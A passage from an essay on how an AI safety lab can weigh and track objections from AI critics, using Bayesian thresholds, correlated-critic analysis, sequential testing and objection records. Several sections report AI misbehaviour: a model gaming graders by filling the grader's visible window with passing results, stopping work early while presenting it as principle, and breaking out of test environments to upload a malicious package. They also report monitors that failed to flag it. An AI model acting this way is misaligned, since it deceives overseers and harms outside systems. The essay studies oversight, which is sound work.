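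They accept that nobody knows much about how false alarms affect real people's responses. A lab also has more control over its staff than a forecaster has over the public. It can set aside a fixed number of hours for quick checks and warn everyone that most of them will find nothing, which seems better than raising the threshold to 58%.

### How much one objection should change the probability

The lab compares the threshold with its probability that the flaw exists. It starts from a prior, the probability it assigned to the flaw before the critic ran, which is 20% in the running example. It could base the prior on how often similar assumptions in its old plans turned out to be false. It should write the prior down before anyone reads the objection, because a reader who finds the objection persuasive may raise the prior and then count the same argument again.

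The lab also needs the critic's likelihood ratio, which it can estimate by planting flaws in sound plans. Suppose the critic objects to 60% of real flaws and 20% of sound assumptions, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3. Out of 100 assumptions as doubtful as this one, 20 are flawed, and the critic objects to 12 of them. The other 80 are sound, and the critic objects to 16 of those. Since 12 of its 28 objections are right, the probability that any one of them is right is about 43%.

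Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after the objection = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds that the assumption is flawed are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, again about 43%. Most of the critic's objections would still be wrong, because sound assumptions outnumber flawed ones. If the critic had looked at the assumption and not objected, the probability of a flaw would have fallen to 8/72, or about 11%.

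Since 43% is above the 40% threshold, the lab should add the fourth sub-problem if it has to decide now. The margin is small, because the lab would lose 4 months by changing and about 4.3 months, in expectation, by continuing.

Readers should record the probability of a flaw instead of a verdict. Someone who put it at 43% and had to choose between "sound" and "flawed" would choose "sound", and the lab might then do nothing, although less demanding precautions can be worthwhile at much lower probabilities. Palmer and Richardson found an equivalent problem with weather forecasts. For users whose cost-loss ratio was very high or very low, a single forecast of rain or no rain was no more useful than knowing how often it usually rains. Probability forecasts were useful to a much wider range of users.

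### Buying a test before making the change

The lab may not have to decide now, because its record already contains a test. The test counts how often the model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answers. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the flaw is real.

If the flaw has a probability of 43%, the test will point to a flaw about 44% of the time. The probability then rises to 87%, and the lab makes the change at a cost of 4. The other 56% of the time the test comes out clean, the probability falls to about 8%, and the lab continues with an expected loss of about 0.77. Altogether the lab can expect to lose

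(0.443 × 4) + (0.557 × 0.77) ≈ 2.2.

Without the test, the best the lab could do was lose 4 months. The test is therorefore worth 1.8 months, and it takes only 0.3 months, or about nine days, so the lab should run it. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. It comes entirely from the chance that the result will change the decision, so a test has no value if the lab would make the same decision whatever the result.

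Two doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, turned this into two thresholds, which de Rooij and colleagues explain. Below the test threshold, the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above the test-treatment threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat whatever the result. Testing makes sense only between the two, and that range narrows if the test is expensive or harmful. For the lab's test, at a cost of 0.3, the range is about 12% to 79%.

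The prior of 20% was already in the range where the test is worth running, so the lab should have run it before the critic said anything. The objection makes the test even more valuable. If the critic had raised no objection, the probability would have fallen to 11%, just below the range, and the lab could have skipped the test and saved nine days. A critic can therefore help the lab decide whether to run a test, even if the lab never makes a large change based on its criticism alone.

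The assumed 90% accuracy is probably too high. A model might leave a trivial hint out of its reasoning but still need to write out a complicated harmful plan, in which case the flaw the test found would matter little for monitoring. If the test were right only 60% of the time, it would save about 0.34 months, barely enough to make up for the time spent running it. The calculation also assumes that the test's mistakes are unrelated to the critic's, which may be false if the critic designed the test.

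### When several critics agree

Asking two more AI critics is usually easier than running an experiment. If three critics with likelihood ratios of 3 all object, and their mistakes are independent, the lab can multiply the ratios to get 27. This raises the probability of a flaw to about 87%, the same as one objection confirmed by a test that is right 90% of the time. But if the three critics are copies that always agree, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at 43%.

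Real critics fall somewhere between. In a simple model, all three give a single shared answer with probability r and otherwise answer independently. For any given assumption, r is also the correlation between two critics' answers. When all three object, their combined likelihood ratio is

[0.6r + 0.6³(1 − r)] / [0.2r + 0.2³(1 − r)].

| Correlation r | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a flaw |
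|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 61% |
| 0.56 | 3.7 | 48% |
| 1 | 3 | 43% |

Three independent critics would all object to the same sound assumption only 0.8% of the time, so even an occasional shared mistake makes unanimous false alarms several times more common.

The 0.56 in the table comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested language models by having them pick the better of two responses and comparing their choices with trusted answers. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right more than 90% of the time. Yet the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

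Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average error correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

By this measure, the three leading models together provided as much information as about 1.4 independent judges, and ten judges built from smaller open models provided as much as about 3.5. The measure does not predict how often a majority vote will be right, so a lab should not put 1.4 into Bayes' theorem as though it were a number of critics. These models were also choosing between two responses, and the judgments of critics of a research agenda may overlap more or less than theirs did.

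Other studies have found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found higher correlation between accurate models, but on one dataset, leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40). Using critics from several companies is therefore sensible but may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

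*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A lab that kept only the objections most of its critics shared could likewise discard correct ones.

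Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research agents to share biases. Agents may have the same weights, architecture and training data, and those trained against the same reward model, which scores a model's answers during training, inherit its biases. These reasons apply equally to AI critics. Adding a person to a group of AI critics is only a partial remedy, since people and AI systems may rely on the same methods and concepts.

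A lab can estimate the overlap by running all its critics on the same set of sound claims and claims with planted flaws. Dividing the share of flawed claims that every critic objected to by the share of sound claims that every critic objected to gives the combined likelihood ratio, without needing a model of how the critics are related. With 40 sound claims, three independent critics with false-alarm rates of 20% would produce about 0.3 unanimous false alarms on average. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.56, they would produce four or five. Forty sound claims are therefore enough to reveal a large overlap, but too few to measure it precisely.

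Planted flaws will probably understate the overlap, because critics trained on similar data may all miss the mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

The lab can also look for critics that make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open ones had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the combined group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. An experiment usually provides better independent evidence than another model's opinion.

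### When evidence arrives over time

Researchers might collect evidence gradually, for example by running the hint test on new tasks every week, with each week's result too noisy to settle the matter. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a method for deciding when to stop collecting such evidence. The lab starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new result. It concludes that the flaw is real if the product reaches an upper boundary, A, and that the assumption is sound if the product falls to a lower boundary, B. Until then, it keeps testing.

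The boundaries depend on the errors that the lab will tolerate. Let α be the probability of declaring a flaw in a sound assumption, and β the probability of passing a flawed one. Then, approximately,

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the upper boundary is 18 and the lower one is about 0.105. Suppose a weekly test goes badly 60% of the time if the flaw is real and 20% of the time if it is not. A bad week multiplies the total by 3, and a clean week multiplies it by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If the first six weeks are bad, clean, bad, bad, clean and bad, the total goes 3, 1.5, 4.5, 13.5, 6.75 and 20.25, so the lab stops and concludes that the flaw is real. Four clean weeks at the start would have reduced the total to 0.0625, and the lab would have stopped and concluded that the flaw is not real.

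The test takes between seven and eight weeks on average, whereas a fixed-length test with about the same error rates would take 11. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Starting from a prior of 20%, these boundaries correspond to probabilities of about 82% and 2.6%. They lie on either side of the 40% threshold because that threshold is for a lab that must decide at once. While more evidence is easy to gather and waiting does little harm, a lab is better off waiting for a clearer answer. A release date would bring the boundaries closer together.

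The lab still needs a prior to use these boundaries. Evidence at the upper boundary would raise a sceptic's probability of a flaw from 5% to 49% and a colleague's from 40% to 92%, although they would agree on how strong the evidence was.

Sequential testing also protects the lab against a persistent critic. If an assumption is sound, the chance that the running total will ever reach 18 is at most 1/18, however long the testing goes on. This guarantee holds only if the lab counts every result, including those that show no problem, and if each result is new evidence, not the same critic's answer to the same question every week.

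Clinical trials face this problem with patients' lives at stake. An independent data monitoring committee examines the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it, but frequent looks make a false alarm more likely. If the committee applied the usual 5% significance threshold at each of five evenly spaced looks, a treatment with no effect would have about a 14% chance of passing at least once.

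Trials therefore demand stronger evidence early on. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* uses the O'Brien-Fleming scheme, which requires a p-value below 0.0031 halfway through the trial, compared with 0.0497 at the end. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatment does nothing. Another scheme, Haybittle-Peto, requires a difference of about three standard errors at any early look at the data and does not require the number of looks to be set in advance.

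Three features of these rules would suit a lab. The first is that researchers set them before the results come in. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, asks researchers to state any stopping guidelines and who will make the final decision. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complain in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that protocols often omit such guidelines or leave them vague.

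Committees also usually need less evidence to stop a trial because of harm than to stop it because the treatment seems to work, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, a law firm's summary of a draft from the US drug regulator. A lab could likewise act on modest evidence that its monitor misses harmful plans, but demand much more before concluding that the monitor works well enough to make auditing unnecessary.

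Finally, the rules leave room for judgement. In a trial of a drug for severe bleeding after childbirth, the committee would reveal early results only if those results gave proof beyond reasonable doubt and would substantially change what doctors prescribe. The trial's plan, *The effect of tranexamic acid on the risk of death and hysterectomy*, uses the Haybittle-Peto rule as a guide but says that no purely mathematical rule can define such proof.

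The comparison with a trial is limited because a lab has only one agenda, whereas a trial randomly assigns hundreds or thousands of patients to one treatment or the other. A lab's researchers may also disagree about whether a week's results were bad, while everyone agrees on what counts as a death.

### Deciding with guessed numbers

A head of research could fairly object that these numbers are guesses, including the 20% prior and the 10 months the flaw would waste. A small change in them can also reverse the result. Lowering the prior from 20% to 18% would bring the probability after the objection just below 40%, and the rule would then favour continuing. A manager who wanted a particular answer could easily choose numbers that produced it, and the arithmetic would make the choice look objective.

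Medicine gives this objection some support. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, the calculated threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis is around 2% to 3%, but most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. This may be because they feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. In one study, allowing for cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the doctors' own 52.5%. Nobody has settled how best to set the threshold. If doctors cannot agree on one for a disease with known death rates, a lab will not find the true threshold for its decomposition.

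A head of research who refuses to use numbers still has a threshold, since they will act on some objections and not others. If they write down the guesses behind it, colleagues can dispute each one, and the lab can vary them to see which matter. Forecasters do something similar because they do not know their users' costs. Palmer and Richardson plot the value of a forecast for every cost-loss ratio, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, measures value for users with different ratios.

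The next table does this for the running example, with the critic's likelihood ratio kept at 3 and the cost of changing kept at 4. Each cell gives the best decision without a test, then the best decision if the lab can run the test at a cost of 0.3.

| Prior, and probability after the objection | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, then 14% | Continue; continue | Continue; test | Continue; test | Change; test |
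| 10%, then 25% | Continue; continue | Continue; test | Change; test | Change; test |
| 20%, then 43% | Continue; continue | Change; test | Change; test | Change; test |
| 40%, then 67% | Continue; test | Change; test | Change; change | Change; change |

Without a test, the lab should change its agenda in nine of the 16 cells and continue with it in the other seven, so the answer depends heavily on the guesses. If a test is available, the lab should test first in 11 of the 16. Two people whose priors differ by a factor of eight, and whose estimates of the loss differ by a factor of four, may therefore still agree on what to do next.

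A lab that distrusts even these ranges can use rules that need only a ranking of costs:

1. Start with the cheapest response that would reduce the loss.
2. If a test costs much less than the change and could alter the decision, run the test first.
3. Count critics built on similar models as one critic until someone has measured their overlap.
4. Ask for less evidence to add a safeguard than to remove one.
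5. Do not change the decomposition or the goal on the opinions of AI critics alone. Wait for evidence of another kind, such as an experiment or an argument that people on another team have checked.

Most labs could apply these thresholds without agreeing on any number, because relabelling some examples clearly takes less work than replacing a method, even if the difference is hard to quantify.

Neither the table nor the rules work well when the possible loss is enormous. If the flaw could lead the lab to release a dangerous model, L might be 1,000 months or more. The threshold would then be 0.4%, and almost every objection would pass it. The basic rule goes wrong here because it assumes that an unnecessary change costs only the work involved. Taking people off a sound method could also let a dangerous model through. De Rooij and colleagues give a more general formula that allows for this.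 Let H be the harm done by changing when the assumption is sound, and B the benefit of changing when it is flawed. The threshold is

H / (H + B).

In the running example, H is 4 and B is 10 − 4 = 6, so the threshold is 40% as before. It would still be 40% if H were 400 and B were 600. When both mistakes could be catastrophic, the lab has to judge which would be worse, and it can't do that from the size of one possible catastrophe alone. The threshold is very low only for changes that add protection and remove nothing important.

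The rules are also of little use when no test exists. Suppose the critic objects that solving all three sub-problems would not be enough. No decomposition is known to be sound, so the lab has no likelihood ratio for such objections, and it cannot run a 90% test. Under the fifth rule, the lab would then keep the existing decomposition indefinitely, however good the objection was, unless people on another team could check the argument themselves. If one of them thinks the objection has a 5% chance of being right and another thinks 50%, averaging the two figures would hide the disagreement. The lab should record both figures with the reasons for each, and ask each person what would change their mind.

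## Answer every objection on the record so that sound ones are not ignored

An evidence threshold only helps with objections that somebody considers. Labs can easily lose track of a sound objection, even though few would knowingly ignore one. For example, a manager might agree that the critic has a point, but nobody takes on the work, and a year later the agenda still has the same flaw. A lab can guard against this by recording an answer to every objection and later checking whether the work changed.

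### How objections get lost

People who judge objections to their own plan may question unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 may be an example. The company asked 16 employees whether the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher within that time.

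METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) warned that Anthropic's follow-up conversations might have pressured people to change their answers. METR later saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it learned that one of the five people had never directly answered the question. Even if every conversation was fair, Anthropic rechecked only the answers that implied more risk, so the rechecking could only make the model look less capable.

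Past investment can also make people reluctant to change course. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive who divides research funds between two parts of a company. Students who had chosen a division themselves, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it more new money than any other group did. Staw and two colleagues later followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks tended to write off bad loans after their senior managers had changed. An alignment lab can get a similar benefit by asking someone other than its head of research to judge the objection.

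A change of course can also look like failure. In 1980, Staw and Jerry Ross asked people to rate fictional administrators. People gave higher ratings to those who kept to one policy than to those who tried several in turn, and the highest ratings to those whose persistence eventually succeeded. A head of research who drops a sub-problem may fear the same judgement, especially if the lab has published its agenda. Anthropic's promise to avoid weakening its public goals is sensible, but it could make staff reluctant to abandon a goal that an objection has undermined.

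Finally, a lab can agree with an objection instead of acting on it. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on aligning far more capable systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's record and described its general approach. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

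The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Former employees give one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for its priorities. But if a company agrees only in general terms that more needs doing, nobody can check later whether it was done. An AI critic is in a weaker position than these employees because it cannot resign in protest or write an open letter.

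### Claude's review of the Opus 4.8 assessment

The closest documented case of a lab answering AI criticism of its alignment work is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May. A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran before release. Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the alignment section to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out concerns staff had raised.

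Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to write a short opinion for publication, ignoring typos. The model could read many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, including the vast majority of the discussion about the assessment, and could send other AI agents to investigate particular points. In earlier attempts, it had found its own review of the previous model, Opus 4.7, and written something very similar. Anthropic therefore told it to avoid earlier reviews and listed places where it might find them. This is direct evidence that a lab should hide old critiques from a critic on its first run. Otherwise, an objection that appears in two successive reviews may be a copy, and the lab might mistake it for a second finding.

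The most important objection concerned graders, the programs or models that score an AI system's work during training. In about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what might earn a good score from the grader, even where this differed from what the task was meant to achieve. For example, it sometimes chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training, but concluded that it had not led to more unwanted behaviour.

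In one example from internal use, a grader kept telling the model to continue working because some tests were failing. The grader had access to only the last 400 kilobytes of the record, so the model tried to fill that space with passing results.

Mythos Preview called the draft "a broadly accurate and candid summary" and found no false statements or signs of bad faith. It also made three criticisms:

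1. No evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which means behaving so as to satisfy the training process. Anthropic should acknowledge this more clearly when it concludes that the speculation had no effect on behaviour.
2. The model sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, while its internal activity suggested that it knew it was taking a shortcut. Anthropic should connect these two findings.
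3. Anthropic should confirm that it had checked a claim about behaviour late in training on the version it was releasing.

Anthropic printed the review, called it broadly reasonable, and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming. But its reply did not address the other two points separately, name anyone to develop the measurement, or give a date. Anthropic still concluded in its summary of key findings that the speculation had not led to more unwanted behaviour, and it left out the caveat that Mythos Preview had asked for, which appears only in the review.

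It is hard to tell from the surrounding system cards whether an objection changed anything. According to the website allthings.how, Mythos Preview's review for Opus 4.7 pointed to time pressure, open questions about whether the model recognised when it was being tested, and more limited evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed with that review too.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, twelve days after the Opus 4.8 card. It includes another review by Claude and a new section on grader awareness. Anthropic found that this awareness increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled ordinary use. When Anthropic suppressed it inside the model, the model communicated differently on coding tasks.

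This partly answers the objection. A model can know that a grader exists and still do the task honestly, so measuring awareness does not measure training-gaming. Suppressing the awareness comes closer, because it tests whether the awareness affects behaviour. The card has no section devoted to testing for training-gaming itself.

It is also doubtful that the objection prompted the new work. Twelve days is a short time to design and run such experiments, and Anthropic had already reported preliminary evidence of unspoken grader awareness in Opus 4.8. Without a record linking the two, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic acted on the objection or was already planning the work.

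This case is limited evidence about research agendas, because Mythos Preview reviewed the assessment of one finished model and nobody asked it whether Anthropic was studying the right problems. It was comparing the draft with staff discussions, so it was better placed to notice a concern that staff had raised than one that nobody had thought of. The point about training-gaming may have come from an employee.

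The critic and the model under review also came from the same developer. Mythos Preview was one of two models that Anthropic used to probe Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 simulated investigations, so it had helped to produce some of the evidence. An outside critic would at least not be reviewing its own work.

### What changed between METR's reviews

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's reports arguing that its models pose little risk. It graded each objection as minor, significant or critical, shared draft reviews with Anthropic, and updated them as Anthropic revised the reports. It made no critical objections and agreed each time that the risk was very low.

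In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained Claude Opus 4. One was that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first replied that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. METR had not shown that anything was wrong, but when it asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Anthropic also suggested steps to reduce the pressure on future models.

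The objections in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) led to smaller changes. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not automate dangerous research rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR objected that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", which includes both 1% and 49%. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

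| Report, and date of METR's review | Main objections | What METR dropped after revisions | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | The model might hide bad intentions without writing about them, or recognise that it was being tested | Its list fell from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 and 3 | Both main objections |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The model might recognise tests, and the evidence on the limits of its abilities was weak | 2 significant and 6 minor issues, and one that a private exchange had already resolved | Both main objections |
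| Automated research by Opus 4.6, May 2026 | The survey was weak, and Anthropic did not consider partial automation | 1 significant and 1 minor issue | 4 significant and 3 minor issues |

The two issues that METR dropped in the last review were about wording. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and it had left the word "modest" out of its description of the tool improvements the survey asked about. A few edits could fix both, but fixing the survey itself would have meant running a new one. Across the three reviews, most of the objections that lasted needed new evidence.

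This does not prove that Anthropic ignored METR's comments. The May review covered a February report, which Anthropic had written before it could act on most of them. Whether a model recognises tests is also a hard research question, and Anthropic has continued to study it. By June, its evidence on automated research also included internal measures of acceleration, a model-training task and outside testing by METR.

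Some of METR's advice may have changed Anthropic's practice with no record that it did. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a coding agent, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. By May, Anthropic reported that it was monitoring most internal use of its models. The two figures may not cover the same activity, and Anthropic did not attribute its coverage to METR's advice.

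In 2025, METR objected that Anthropic had paid too little attention to how a model might slow safety work by steering a team in the wrong direction, as opposed to spoiling individual experiments. Any lab that takes an AI critic's advice on its research agenda runs this risk. The final version of METR's review still included the objection, graded as minor.

Outsiders can make these comparisons because METR lists what it dropped. Its agreements with Anthropic for the two 2026 reviews let the company veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, but a lab that wants credible records should not have a veto.

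### Incidents change the work faster

Serious incidents can prompt a lab to act much sooner than objections do. In a September 2026 account, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

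Anthropic found that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both faults, but Anthropic's pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Within about two months of disclosing the first three incidents, Anthropic had added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release process. They include tasks that a model can complete only by probing or breaking out of its isolated environment, a scenario based partly on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and a misconfigured exercise in which a model must find a hidden piece of information but can do so only by attacking a system outside the permitted scope. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer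 Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, though other safeguards would have caught it. This failure gives some support to the objections about written reasoning that the critic raises in the running example.

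These incidents make METR's warnings look more justified. In March, METR suspected that Opus 4.6 might misbehave in ways that Anthropic's assessment had not detected. It said it was more confident that the risk was low because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into outside systems during a test in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. Acting on METR's recommendations might not have prevented the later incidents, however. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, and METR had not recommended one.

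An incident probably prompts faster action because it is hard to dispute and the organisations affected expect an answer. But the resulting tests may fit the last failure too closely, and Anthropic expects its evaluations to still have other gaps. A lab that waits for incidents also finds a flaw only after the flaw has done harm.

The incidents also led Anthropic to revise an earlier conclusion. In July it said Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. A lab should likewise be able to reopen an objection it has already rejected.

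### A disposition for every objection

The US system for handling transport safety recommendations distinguishes between agreeing to a change and making it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order a regulator to change its rules. When the Board sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days by law to say whether it will adopt all, part or none of it, with a timetable or its reasons for refusing. The Board can then rate a promising plan as acceptable while keeping the recommendation open. It closes the recommendation as acceptable only after the regulator has taken suitable action.

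After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the Board recommended reducing flammable vapour in airliners' fuel tanks. Advisers to the aviation regulator at first judged the main remedy too expensive. The regulator's engineers later developed a simpler system, and in 2008 the regulator issued a rule requiring airlines to reduce the danger. The Board's list was not the only reason for the rule, but the recommendation was still open when a cheaper solution appeared.

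An alignment lab can keep a similar record, with five entries for each objection:

1. **A disposition.** The lab accepts the objection, rejects it with reasons, sends it for testing or leaves it open. A reason for rejection should be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong.
2. **An owner.** This is a named person, since every member of a team can assume that someone else is dealing with the objection.
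3. **A date.** If the owner misses it, the original date stays in the record next to the new one.
4. **A condition for closing.** The owner states in advance what will be different once the work is done. Someone other than the owner checks this.
5. **An appeal.** The critic or any employee may challenge a rejection once, before someone who did not make it. A further appeal needs new evidence or a new argument.

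A short reason is enough for each objection that readers set aside during sorting. At a minute each, 51 reasons would take less than an hour to write. The table shows how the lab in the running example might answer some of the other objections.

| Objection | Disposition | Owner | Date | Condition for closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods depend on written reasoning | Accepted | Head of research | 1 March | The agenda includes a check that does not use written reasoning |
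| Written reasoning does not reflect what the model computes | Sent for testing | A researcher on the review team | 15 March | The hint test is complete and the lab has made a decision based on it |
| Nothing covers several copies of the model working together | Left open | Head of research | Review on 1 June | The lab has covered the gap, or someone with the authority has accepted the risk in writing |
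| Judges will rush because the lab pays them per answer | Rejected because it pays by the hour | The reader who checked | Closed | None, unless the lab changes how it pays |

Anthropic could have treated the training-gaming objection in the same way. It might have accepted the objection, named a researcher as owner, set the next system card as the deadline, and made the result of an experiment the condition for closing the objection. Researchers would give the model tasks where a faulty grader accepts a wrong answer, and vary whether the model has reason to think its score will be used in training. Suppose the model knowingly submits the wrong answer in 12% of runs where it expects its score to be used in training and in 2% of the others. The ten-percentage-point difference estimates how much of this behaviour depends on the model's beliefs about training. The true figure could be higher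 if the model sometimes recognises the experiment and behaves well as a result.

A lab's lawyers might reasonably object to such a record. If a model later caused harm, a list of known but unfixed flaws could be damaging evidence in court. Researchers who worry about this may write vaguely or settle objections in conversation. The lab could keep the full record private, let embedded evaluators read it, and publish only totals, which would reduce the legal problem but not remove it. Without the record, though, the lab's leaders may not know which flaws their staff have accepted as real.

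### Counting objections that changed the work

The lab should count how many accepted objections led to changed work. A simple measure is

follow-through = accepted objections whose promised change is complete / accepted objections whose original date has passed.

If ten accepted objections have passed their deadlines and the lab has made the promised change for four of them, follow-through is 40%. Objections not yet due do not affect the figure, so the lab has no reason to delay accepting new ones.

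Like a count of answered defeaters, this measure is easy to inflate with trivial objections, even unintentionally. Suppose the lab also accepts 30 requests to add a citation or reword a sentence, and completes all of them. Follow-through rises to 34 out of 40, or 85%, while the same six important objections remain unanswered. A lab can also improve the figure in less obvious ways:

- It can reject difficult objections, or leave them open, so that they never count as accepted.
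- It can count a revised document as changed work. By that standard, METR's two wording corrections in May were as valuable as a new survey would have been.
- It can take credit for work it had already planned.
- It can instruct the critic to raise objections that are easy to fix.

Reporting the figure separately for each level of revision would expose the first kind of inflation, because the 30 small edits, none of which changes even an experiment, would be counted on their own. The lab should also publish the number of objections under each disposition, how long the open ones have waited, and any changes to the critic's instructions. An owner who claims that an objection caused a change should be able to show the plan as it stood before the objection arrived.

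None of this would reveal whether the lab is rejecting sound objections. To estimate how often it does, the lab could take ten old objections that later proved right and show them, with the plans from that time, to decision-makers who do not know the outcome. If they reject four, that is a rough sign that the lab rejects many sound objections of that kind. The true share could be higher, because the test leaves out objections that the lab rejected and never learned were right.

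## Limit changes so that the lab does not overreact

A lab that acts on every objection will change its agenda constantly, because even a good critic objects to many things that are sound. Suppose a plan rests on 15 sound assumptions, and the critic has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to each one, independently of the others. The average number of false alarms is

15 × 0.2 = 3,

and the probability of at least one is

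1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%.

Almost every review would then force a change to a sound plan. If each change took 4 months of the team's time, like adding the fourth sub-problem in the running example, three changes would take a year.

A critic cautious enough to have only a 5% chance of raising any false alarm among the 15 assumptions would probably miss most of the real flaws, because it could object to no more than about 0.3% of sound assumptions.

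The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a critic that misunderstands one method may object to everything that depends on it. Suppose the critic gives the same answer for all 15 assumptions in half of its reviews and judges them separately in the other half. It still raises an average of three false alarms per review, and the probability of at least one falls to about 58%. But in one review out of ten it would object to every assumption in a sound plan, and readers might mistake the plan for a disaster.

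Setting an evidence threshold for each objection does not stop the lab from overreacting, because the threshold does not account for the disruption that several changes cause together. In the running example, a single objection was enough to pass the 40% threshold, so an objection to any equally doubtful assumption would pass too.

### Why people accept weak objections from AI

These calculations assume that readers judge each objection correctly, but automation bias may lead them to misjudge some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

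Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

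Teaching people about AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors offered the unaltered advice scored 85% on average, while those offered advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73%.

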